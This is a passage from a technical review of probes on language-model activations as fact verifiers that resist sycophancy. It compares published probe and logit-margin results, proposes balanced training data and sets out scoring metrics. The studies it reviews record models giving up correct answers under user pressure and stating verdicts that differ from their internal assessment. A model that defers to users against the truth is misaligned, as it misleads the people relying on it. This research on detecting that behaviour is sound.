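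The format of the answers may also matter. The plain claims state the fact in words, while the truth of a reply like "I believe the best answer is (D)" depends on what D stood for several lines earlier. The probe also averages over the whole reply, and most of the tokens come before the letter, so they can reflect the choice only if the model has already made it.

Difficulty and format can't explain everything, because the base models faced the same kind of questions and scored 0.74. They may explain why even that score is so far below 0.99. A useful control would test the plain-fact probes on the same questions with no user opinion, using correct and incorrect letters as replies. The opinion would be the cause if the score were high, and the format or difficulty would be the cause if it were still close to 0.55. Ying and colleagues don't report such a control, so their result shows that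 a plain-fact probe fails on this kind of answer, but not that sycophancy is the cause.

### Reconciling the transfer results

Pandey proposes that the studies reached different results because they looked at different levels of the model. Two tasks can share heads that write in different directions for each task. Comparing single directions would then show little overlap between the tasks, while comparing the heads, or the subspace they write to, would show a lot.

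That is true of heads in general, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. The probes that scored 0.83–0.85 were difference-of-means probes, each a single direction. Since a single direction transferred in one study and failed in the other, differences between the tests must explain the results.

The direction of transfer isn't the explanation either. Pandey went from sycophancy to plain statements, but Ying and colleagues tried that too and got 0.60 on definitional claims. Nor is it likely to be model size, since they saw similar failures in Llama 8B and 70B. These differences remain:

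| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | Replies that abandon the model's own answer for the user's | Prompts in which the user's answer is wrong |
| Cases where the model resisted | Left out | Kept |
| Where the probe reads | Average over the reply | Last token of the prompt, before the reply |
| Questions | Hard multiple choice, answered with a letter | Trivia, with the answer in words |

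The two studies' labels are more similar than they look. In the version with only correct original answers, the user is wrong in every sycophantic example and right in every honest one, so both studies separate wrong opinions from right ones. The wrong opinions in Pandey's data include those the model was about to reject, which could make them easier to recognise. But that can't explain the high score for Qwen3 8B, which had rejected none of them.

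By elimination, the most important differences seem to be the questions and the reading position. Trivia answers are facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, and a probe at the end of the prompt reads the model's reaction to a named answer before it replies. If this is right, plain facts and wrong opinions share a usable direction when the claim is simple and stated in words, and the failure on exam questions is weaker evidence about fact-checking than the headline result suggests. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same model, which is needed to settle this.

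### Being right and standing firm

Genadi and colleagues found a similar separation in conversations where the user only expresses doubt. They trained probes on individual attention heads to distinguish replies that gave up a correct answer from replies that kept it. They then compared the probes' directions with a "truthful" direction from inference-time intervention, an earlier method for steering models towards accurate answers.

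About a third of the 32 most informative attention heads were the same for truthfulness and sycophancy. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.22, so the truthfulness direction points slightly away from the sycophancy direction but is mostly unrelated to it. Steering Gemma 3 4B along the truthfulness direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but didn't change the share of correct answers it abandoned. Steering against the sycophancy direction reduced that share from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma 3 4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B.

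The steering results are better evidence than the cosine similarity, because Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether probes agree. The steering results suggest that, in these models, representing the correct answer is partly separate from sticking to it. This is mildly encouraging for a verifier. If giving in doesn't work by changing the truthful direction, a truth probe might stay accurate even when the model gives a wrong answer. Genadi and colleagues didn't test whether the probe stays accurate in such cases.

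### Truth or agreement?

Training a probe directly on sycophantic examples brings another danger, because the probe may learn to detect agreement. The possible combinations of claim and reply show why:

| User's claim | Model's reply | Is the claim true? | Does the reply agree? | Is the reply correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | Agrees | No | Yes | No |
| The Earth is flat | Disagrees | No | No | Yes |
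| The Earth is round | Agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Earth is round | Disagrees | Yes | No | No |

Many sycophancy datasets contain only the two "flat" rows, in which agreeing and being wrong always go together. A detector of agreement therefore gets a perfect score on them. Because the claim's truth never varies, a probe can't learn to detect it from these datasets.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a steering vector on both sides of 25 topics. The vector was the average activation before Llama 3 8B disagreed with a user minus the average before it agreed. Adding it to the model reduced sycophancy but also made the model less willing to confirm that the Earth is round.

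The effect was much larger on topics where the model normally agreed with either side, such as cats versus dogs. Agreement on those topics fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%, while agreement with correct statements of settled fact fell by 14% from a baseline of 96%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the drop in agreement with correct ones, because the model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat to begin with.

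Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement occupied clearly different subspaces at layer 8, although the vector overlapped about equally with both. A better-chosen probe might therefore tell them apart, but the subspaces may simply distinguish taste from fact. Six of the seven topics on which the model agreed with both sides were matters of taste, and the seventh concerned a common belief about sugar. The model also never substantially accepted any of the false hard facts, so the experiment could not show what a probe would read when it does.

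Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem with a vector built from opinion questions. In some of their test questions, the sycophantic answer was "Disagree" because the user had rejected the statement. Strong steering towards sycophancy should have made SmolLM3 more likely to choose the user's side, but the average probability of that choice fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The vector was pushing the model towards the word "Agree", even when the user disagreed. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, the vector largely continued to favour "Agree" under its new letter. The pattern was much less clear in the other two models.

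In SmolLM3's open-ended replies, the same kind of vector did raise sycophancy from 23 to 50 points out of 100, as judged by another language model. But all 20 prompts ended by asking for agreement, so a vector that merely made the model more agreeable would have produced the same result.

Baez and colleagues' study of factual and opinion sycophancy shows how joint training can hide this. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on one kind transferred poorly to the other, but a probe trained on half of each scored 0.92 on both. As with the truth types, a single direction could classify both kinds despite the poor transfer. But opinions about taste or politics have no truth value, so a probe that scores 0.92 on them must be detecting something other than truth, most likely that the model has given in. In the factual data, the user was always wrong at the start, so giving in was the same as being wrong.

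### Training data that separates them

Two recent datasets are designed so that agreement does not always mean error. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) trains probes on replies to professors who state a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany. Some of the professors are right, and honest agreement with them makes up 29% of the negative examples. A probe that has only learned to detect agreement should misclassify these examples.

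A probe's overall score may not reveal that it detects only agreement. Such a probe would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of negative examples that disagree and tie with the 29% that agree, giving an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. That would pass for a good result in much of this literature. The score on the agreeing replies alone is the one that matters, because an agreement detector gets 0.5 there, which is chance.

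*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) goes further by giving a true claim and its false counterpart exactly the same assistant reply, such as "Yes, that's right", so that only the claim's truth differs. Users present each pair in ten different formats. A probe therefore can't use agreement to tell the true claim from the false one. However, the replies are fixed text that the model might not have written itself, so the activations may differ from those of a model that a user has actually talked into agreeing.

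For fact verification, the training data should go one step beyond both and vary the user's stance independently of the truth:

| Claim | Neutral prompt | User says it is true | User says it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sphinx stands west of the Nile | True | True | True |
| The Sphinx stands east of the Nile | False | False | False |

Each example is labeled by whether the claim is true, regardless of the user's opinion, the model's answer, or whether the model's internal assessment has changed. If every combination of claim truth and user stance has the same number of examples, a probe gains nothing by detecting the user's stance. If the probe reads the reply as well as the prompt, each combination also needs replies that agree and disagree with the user.

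Unlike in the expectation-inverted set, prompts that tell the model to lie should keep the literal truth as their label, as in Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training. Opinions are better left out of training and used as a check, since a probe that responds strongly to whether the model agrees with an opinion about cats and dogs is probably not detecting truth. The claims should be in words and mostly within the model's knowledge. Like the prompts for choosing a layer, the training set should include prompts that only express doubt and enough cases in which framing changed the model's verdict.

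No study has tested a probe trained on exactly this design. The evidence that it would work comes from Ying and colleagues and from Baez and colleagues, who both recovered high scores with joint training, but on kinds of prompt that were also in the training data. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as varied as possible, and warn that the probe may still miss a new kind of deception.

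## Whether a probe beats the model's own output scores

A probe trained on balanced claims and opinions needs labelled examples and access to activations, which companies rarely grant for their commercial models. If the logit margin already separated true claims from false ones and only the cut-off between the two answers were misplaced, a verifier could move the cut-off without that access.

### A verdict lost to one number

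Villuri and colleagues tested this objection in September 2026, in the experiment where a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, accepted all 1,200 conclusions. They wrote 30 forms of logical argument on 20 subjects each, which gave 600 valid conclusions, and paired each with an invalid one that had one change of meaning, such as an added "not".

The model's logit margin for "yes" over "no" was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer switches. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins, so moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9, where "yes" is about 19 times as probable as "no", raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cut-off on 29 argument forms and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form.

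Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels. But it relied on half the conclusions being valid, and in fact verification the share of users' claims that are true is usually unknown.

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new cut-off. They moved the average margin almost to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, and they left the ranking of the conclusions largely intact. Letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90.2%, so reasoning probably did more than move the cut-off. The base version of the model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the misplaced cut-off doesn't come from training the model to please users.

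In the 0.6B model, a linear probe on layer 18, also tested on argument forms it hadn't seen, ranked the conclusions better than the margin did. The probe's advantage was much smaller in larger Qwen3 models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
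| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written accuracy was low mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

Because both AUROCs are close to the maximum, the probe's advantage of 0.01 roughly halves the ordering errors. In the 4B model, the margin puts 2.1% of valid–invalid pairs in the wrong order, and the probe puts 1.1%. The probe classified 95.0% of conclusions correctly, compared with 92.7% for the margin with a fitted cut-off. However, the estimated difference in AUROC is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.019. The probe correctly classified 52 of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model had misjudged, but its overall accuracy implies that it misclassified about 30 that the model had judged correctly.

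Some of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. In the 0.6B model, it scored 0.962 with the premises in the prompt and 0.817 without them. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped their roles. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

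Comparing the probe with the margin can show why a model's answers carry no information. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | What recovers the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cut-off |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to activations |
| Absent | Low | About as low | Neither |

The 0.6B model's logic verdicts were mostly miscalibrated. The probe's extra 0.08 suggests that a small part was also concealed.

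To check that the method doesn't find a hidden verdict in every task, the researchers gave the same model a maze task. An ant makes moves such as "3 units left", and the model must classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't indicate whether it was correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

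The model again answered yes every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to recover. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. The margin's ranking on these shorter paths is so poor that a better cut-off would gain little. They are therefore the study's best example of a verdict that needs access to activations, although the probe's signal is weak too.

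Another failure doesn't fit any of the three cases. When the 4B model had to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin had an AUROC of only 0.03 under one ordering of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Moving the cut-off can't fix this. Reversing the margin's sign would, but a verifier would need labelled examples to know that the sign was wrong.

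### When the written answer gives itself away

Villuri and colleagues also had the models write their own conclusions and trained probes on the models' activations to predict which were correct. A classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, did as well as the probes or better. When two language models judged correctness by a strict standard, the classifier scored 0.947 on the 4B model's answers and the probe scored 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so many errors were obvious from the text.

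This shows that a probe trained on free text needs a text-only comparison, although the activations may still contain something more. The sycophancy studies rarely include such a comparison, but Duszenko's does.

### What an opinion could do to the margin

Villuri and colleagues didn't test user opinions. Whether their repair would work for opinions depends on whether an opinion shifts every claim's margin by the same amount. The margins in the table are invented, and a positive margin means the model favours "true".

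| Claim | True? | Neutral | "I think it's true", even push | "I think it's false", even push | "I think it's true", uneven push | "I think it's false", uneven push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 5 | 11 | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| The Sphinx is west of the Nile | yes | 1 | 7 | −5 | 4 | −7 |
| The Sphinx is east of the Nile | no | −1 | 5 | −7 | 7 | −4 |
| Chicago is in Canada | no | −5 | 1 | −11 | −4 | −6 |
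| *Correct with cut-off at 0* | | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| *Correct with best cut-off* | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With an even push, the user's opinion raises every margin by 6 for "I think it's true" and lowers it by 6 for "I think it's false". The model's verdict then always matches the user's opinion, but setting the cut-off at 6 for the first framing and −6 for the second restores every verdict. This correction requires knowing the framing, because no single cut-off gets more than 8 of the 12 verdicts in the neutral and even-push columns right.

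An uneven push causes fewer mistakes at first, but no cut-off can correct them. When the user says "I think it's true", the false claim about the Sphinx has the highest margin, so any cut-off that rejects it also rejects both true claims.

In general, an opinion leaves a true claim T ranked above a false claim F only if

neutral margin of T − neutral margin of F > push on F − push on T

The neutral margins of the two Sphinx claims differ by 2. Adding "I think it's true" shifts one margin by 8 and the other by 3. The difference between these shifts is 5, which is more than the original gap of 2, so the order of the claims reverses.

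If a user were equally reliable on every claim, rational updating on their opinion would also shift the log-odds of every claim by the same amount, because it would multiply the odds by a fixed ratio. A new cut-off can therefore correct for the user's opinion when the model treats it as ordinary evidence, even if the model gives that evidence far too much weight.

### How far stated beliefs shift the odds

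Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured such shifts in log-odds:

change = log[ p₂ / (1 − p₂) ] − log[ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for an outcome before and after the change in the prompt. A logit margin is also a log-odds, but the probabilities in *BASIL* are percentages the models stated in their replies. The prompt first mentioned nobody's belief, then a named person's belief that the outcome would occur, then the user's belief that it would. The last column below shows what a probability of 50% would become after the total change, assuming natural logarithms.

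| Model | Named person's belief | Further change when it is the user's | Total | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 54% |

GPT-4o mini responded mostly to someone holding the belief, whoever it was, while the two small Llama models responded only when the user held it. A correction fitted to "Maria thinks" would therefore fail on "I think" in some models. Cut-offs are sensitive even to neutral changes in wording. When Villuri and colleagues applied the 0.6B model's cut-off to other phrasings of the question, accuracy was 77–83% if the average margins were similar but 63–75% if they were about two standard deviations apart. *RBCorr* (2026),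 which corrects models' preferences for particular answer labels, also found that log-probabilities depend heavily on the model, dataset and prompt format.

*BASIL* also illustrates why calibrating a model on neutral prompts isn't enough to remove the effect of a user's opinion, and why the calibration data must contain opinions. Atwell and colleagues corrected the models' initial probabilities and applied the same correction to the later ones. On the log-odds scale, this adds the same amount with and without the user's belief, so it cancels out of the difference. Mistral's total went from 0.64 to 0.65.

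These averages cover forecasts of how conversations will end and judgements about morality and social norms. They don't show whether the push was even, and many of the questions have no settled answer.

### Is the push even?

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, provide some evidence that it is not. They used multiple-choice questions and 13 versions of open models, taken at different stages of training. The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the user's option in log-probability, and the push is how much of that lead the user's statement removes:

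push = gap before − gap after

When a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A model can switch to the user's option only if the objection shifts its scores by at least the original gap between the two answers, so in these models the shift must have been larger where the model was more certain.

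That rules out a constant shift for this kind of pressure, but a new cut-off could still work. If the push grew steadily with the gap, it would bring the margins closer together without changing their order.

The average shift in a model's output scores when a prompt states a belief doesn't show whether a cut-off could separate true claims from false ones. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compare logit margins with and without a stated belief and try to bring the average difference to zero, but large shifts in opposite directions could also average to zero. A plot of individual cases is more informative. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) plots a model's support for each side of 60 disputes when the prompt calls that side "my" opinion against its support when the prompt calls it "their" opinion.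 If the wording shifted every score equally, the points would lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. The same plot for true and false claims would show whether a cut-off could separate them.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separated the cut-off from the ranking using only the models' answers. They challenged seven models on questions that the models had consistently answered correctly, where the user was wrong, and on questions they had consistently answered incorrectly, where the user was right. H is how often a model gives in when the user is right, and F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong:

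discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a lower c means the model agrees with the user more readily. Suppose a model agrees 90% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong. Its d′ is then 1.8. If pressure raises these rates to 98% and 60%, d′ is still 1.8 and only the cut-off, c, has moved. If the rates instead become 95% and 70%, d′ falls to 1.1, which means the model now distinguishes the two cases less well.

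When users cited a source that the models couldn't check, five of the seven models gave in more readily and four became worse at discriminating. Stronger wording had little further effect. Telling the models to change an answer only when given checkable evidence mostly moved the cut-off, and it improved discrimination in only one model.

So some forms of pressure seem to damage the ranking as well as move the cut-off. But the calculation assumes that the model's tendency to give in varies equally in both groups of questions. If it doesn't, moving the cut-off alone can change d′. The measure also describes decisions to give in, so the ranking of claims by logit margin could behave differently.

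### A probe against the margin under pressure

In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) come closest to comparing a probe with the margin when a user states an opinion. They trained a linear truth probe on sparse autoencoder features from neutral prompts. A user then asserted a wrong answer, and the model wrote a short explanation ending in a verdict on whether the user was right. Their score is the probe's reading of the true claim in a neutral prompt minus its average reading over the model's reply. A large score should mean that the model recognised the truth but wrote something less truthful.

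| Model | Score from the probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.50 |

These are AUROCs for predicting which replies agreed with the user. The probe-based score did better than the margin in all three models, but the comparison favored it. The probe-based score averages over the whole reply, including the line with the verdict, so it could partly detect a verdict the model had already written. The margin compares the probabilities of the two verdict lines before the model has written anything, when it is about to begin an explanation and neither line is likely to come next. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of reasoning by prompting for an answer before they read the logits.

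The user was also wrong in every example, so the results show how well each score predicts whether the model will give in to the user, not how well it predicts whether a claim is true. A fair test would read the probe and the margin at the same token, include users who are right, and fit a separate cut-off for each framing. No published study appears to have done this.

### Facts on which a probe ranks better

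Without an opinion in the prompt, the evidence on factual questions is divided. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, asked four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether answers to medical exam questions were correct. Their probe beat two measures of the model's uncertainty by 6–11 AUROC points, but it only matched

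P(True) = P(Yes) / [ P(Yes) + P(No) ]

This equals the sigmoid of the logit margin, so it ranks answers in the same order. A probe can therefore beat several output-based scores without providing any information beyond the margin.

A probe may still give more realistic probabilities. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence did (0.756 versus 0.758), but its average calibration error was about half as large. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was correct 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated confidence might correct much of this overconfidence without a probe.

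The best evidence that activations contain something extra comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They score a model's knowledge of a question as

K = pairs with the right answer ranked above the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so raising or lowering their scores by the same amount doesn't change which one scores higher. A misplaced cut-off therefore can't explain a gap in K.

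The study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Across three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms (as 0.70 is to 0.50) than that of the best output score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

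One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
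| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *Pairs in the right order* | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, but it scores every answer below 0.5. A verifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore reject them all, including "Volvo Buses". So the probe has a threshold problem too, and a perfect ranking within one question isn't enough to determine whether a single claim is true.

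The comparison also favoured the probe somewhat, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on similar questions, while P(True) involved no training. In practice the gain was small. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled answers gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer and 21.2% for the model's usual reply.

The probe may have beaten P(True) in Gekhman and colleagues' study but not in the medical study because the wrong answers were chosen differently. Mishra and colleagues took one wrong option per question from an exam. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers that the model itself had produced, such as "BMW", and the model is more likely to rate those highly. It could rate a user's false belief just as highly, and a probe might then add more than it did on the exam questions.

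### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, builds the comparison between answers into the probe. The method reads the activation at the last token of each option in a multiple-choice question. On questions that the model is known to answer correctly, it computes

w = average of [ activation of the correct option − mean activation of the wrong options ]

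For a new question, the method multiplies each option's activation by w, as in an ordinary linear probe, and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. This identified the correct option with 70–87% balanced accuracy in eight models that had been told to answer wrongly, where guessing would give 25%. On open trivia questions without that instruction, the method picked the correct answer from the model's own candidates 71% of the time, while the model's most frequent answer was correct 56% of the time. Dingeto doesn't compare the method with a logit margin on those questions.

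Subtracting the alternatives removes anything that affects all the options equally, such as the topic, but not the effect of an opinion that names one of them. If the opinion comes after the options, it can't affect their activations. It can still affect the logit margin, which is measured at the end of the prompt. A verifier without access to activations could avoid the opinion's effect by deleting it and running the model again, provided it can separate the opinion from the claim.

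## Building and testing a probe-based fact verifier

A probe-based verifier is worth building only if it is more accurate than deleting the user's opinion and asking the model again, or if it works when the opinion can't be cleanly deleted. No complete verifier of this kind seems to have been published, but most of its parts exist.

### From a message to a decision

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the Great Sphinx is on the east bank of the Nile. What else should I see on that side?" The verifier first extracts the claim as a plain sentence, "The Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile." A language model can do this, but it may drop a qualification or miss a presupposition. It may also correct the claim while restating it, and then the verifier would mark as true a claim the user never made. No later step would catch these mistakes.

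The verifier then runs the claim under the user's framing. It keeps the conversation unchanged and appends the extracted claim and a fixed question such as "True or false?", both hidden from the user, because a reply about nearby monuments may not include a verdict. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the added claim, and the model writes its verdict after the question. The user's opinion can affect both the probe reading and the verdict because it comes before the added claim. The probe would only repeat the neutral reading if it read a claim placed before the opinion.

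The probe needs access to the model's layers and labelled training data in which the user's stance varies independently of the truth. Ordinary probes are specific to one language model (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025, *Beyond Token Probes*), so a new model usually requires a new probe.

Finally, the verifier compares the probe with the written verdict. The cut-offs here are only examples.

| Probe's probability that the claim is true | Model writes "true" | Model writes "false" |
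|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Answer "true" | Flag |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.1 or less | Flag | Answer "false" |

A flag shows that the probe's result differs from the model's written verdict, but not which is right. In Villuri and colleagues' 4B model, replacing the written verdict with the probe's would have corrected some verdicts but made more than half as many correct ones wrong. A flagged claim should go to a second check, such as a neutral prompt or a web search. Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right either, because the model may have learned a falsehood that both the probe and the verdict reflect. Also, a probe that had only learned to predict the verdict would almost never raise a flag.

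Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement with two cut-offs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low, and sends prompts with scores in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

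### Scoring the verifier

A test of robustness to framing should present every claim under every framing. With N claims, the basic scores are

accuracy under framing f = claims judged correctly under f / N

worst-framing accuracy = the lowest of those accuracies

flip share = claims whose verdict is not the same under every framing / N

The next table shows them applied to 100 invented claims, half of them true, under three framings. "User right" means the user correctly says whether a claim is true or false. Each row is one pattern of results, and the last four columns show how many claims follow it.

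| Correct when neutral? | Correct when user right? | Correct when user wrong? | Model's verdict | Probe | Always contradicts the user | Asks again without the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 54 | 74 | 0 | 84 |
| yes | yes | no | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | 3 | 84 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
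| no | no | no | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |

Adding up the rows gives the scores:

| | Model's verdict | Probe | Always contradicts the user | Asks again without the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, neutral | 84% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy, user right | 95% | 86% | 0% | 84% |
| Accuracy, user wrong | 54% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| Worst-framing accuracy | 54% | 80% | 0% | 84% |
| Flip share | 41% | 15% | 100% | 0% |

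A verifier that always contradicts the user would score perfectly on a dataset in which every user is wrong. Including users who are right exposes the flaw, because the verifier gets all of those cases wrong.

The flip share should be read alongside the accuracies, because a verifier that called every claim false would never flip but would be right only half the time. Flips also differ in their effect on accuracy. Of the model's 41 flips, 30 made a correct verdict wrong, and the other 11 made a wrong verdict correct because the user happened to be right.

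If the verifier can abstain, each framing needs two more numbers:

coverage = claims answered / N

accuracy when answering = correct answers / claims answered

Without the coverage figure, a verifier could abstain whenever a user expressed an opinion and still look accurate.

A hundred claims is too few for a reliable test. At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 claims. Adding more framings of the same claims doesn't solve this, because results for the same claim tend to be correlated.

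### Keeping shortcuts out of the test

All versions of a claim, including its negation, should be in the same data split. If one version of the Sphinx claim were in the training set and another in the test set, the probe could classify the test version correctly by memorising the answer.

The test also needs whole families of framing that are absent from training. A researcher might train on stated beliefs and appeals to authority, test on presuppositions and bare doubt, and then swap the two. Choosing the layer and cut-off counts as training, so it shouldn't use the held-out framings. Kramár and colleagues used test sets that all differed in kind from their training and validation data, partly to avoid tuning the cut-off to the test. With these test sets, they found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts failed on long ones. In live use, nobody can know in advance how a user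 will frame a claim, so a verifier should use the same cut-off for every framing unless it can detect which one is present.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, show how much a test on familiar data can miss. They had three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with either word, so the probe could not rely on an answer's length or style, or on the word alone. No question appeared in more than one split, and they chose the layer on the trivia data before testing on two other datasets. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B.

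| Training labels | TriviaQA (new questions) | HaluEval | PopQA (obscure subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct or incorrect | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Appended word right or wrong | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The two probes looked equally good on trivia, but the one with balanced labels transferred much better. Across the three models, it did better on five of the six transfer tests. As noted in the paper, the labels may not be the only reason, because the two probes also read different tokens.

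The best probes in this experiment were small neural networks, and Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. The task may have favoured the networks. If a model represents the answer's correctness and the appended word separately, a neural network can detect whether the two match, but a linear probe can't.

### Asking again without the opinion

The verifier in the last column of the scores table removes the opinion and asks the model about the claim alone. If it removes the opinion perfectly, the prompt is the same under every framing. If the model also always picks its most probable answer, the verdict can't flip, and accuracy under every framing equals the model's neutral accuracy. In the invented example, this verifier beats the probe on worst-framing accuracy and flip share, even though the probe resists wrong opinions far better than the model's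 own verdict does.

For a short, self-contained claim like the one about the Sphinx, a probe is therefore probably unnecessary. The probe-based design has to extract the claim anyway, and asking the model about the extracted claim on its own takes only one more short prompt and works with any commercial model. To be worth using, a probe would have to be more accurate with the framing present than the model is with the framing removed. A probe might achieve this, since Gekhman and colleagues' probes ranked answers better than the models' own scores did, but it is a much harder test than beating a sycophantic verdict.

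Some opinions are harder to remove. A chemist might write, "It melted at 58 degrees, so I think the sample is pure." The temperature is evidence for the claim, and it would be lost if everything the user said in support of the claim were deleted. A draft article may bias the reader through its choice of facts without stating an opinion. In a long conversation, a claim may depend on earlier turns in which the model agreed with the user several times. Rewriting can often make such a claim self-contained, but the rewriter has to separate evidence from persuasion, which can be as hard as checking the claim.

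These cases need a probe, but there is little evidence yet that a probe would work on them. They involve the same kinds of context that shifted probes' readings in Schouten and colleagues' experiments with premises and reversed them in Lampinen and colleagues' role plays. A good test set would include a group of claims whose framing two human editors can't remove without losing information, and evaluators would report the probe's advantage on that group separately.

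Probes may also cost less to run. Asking about every claim in a long answer takes many extra prompts, whereas a probe can reuse activations that the model computes while writing the answer. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. This saving disappears if the verifier needs a language model to extract each claim first.

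### The other baseline

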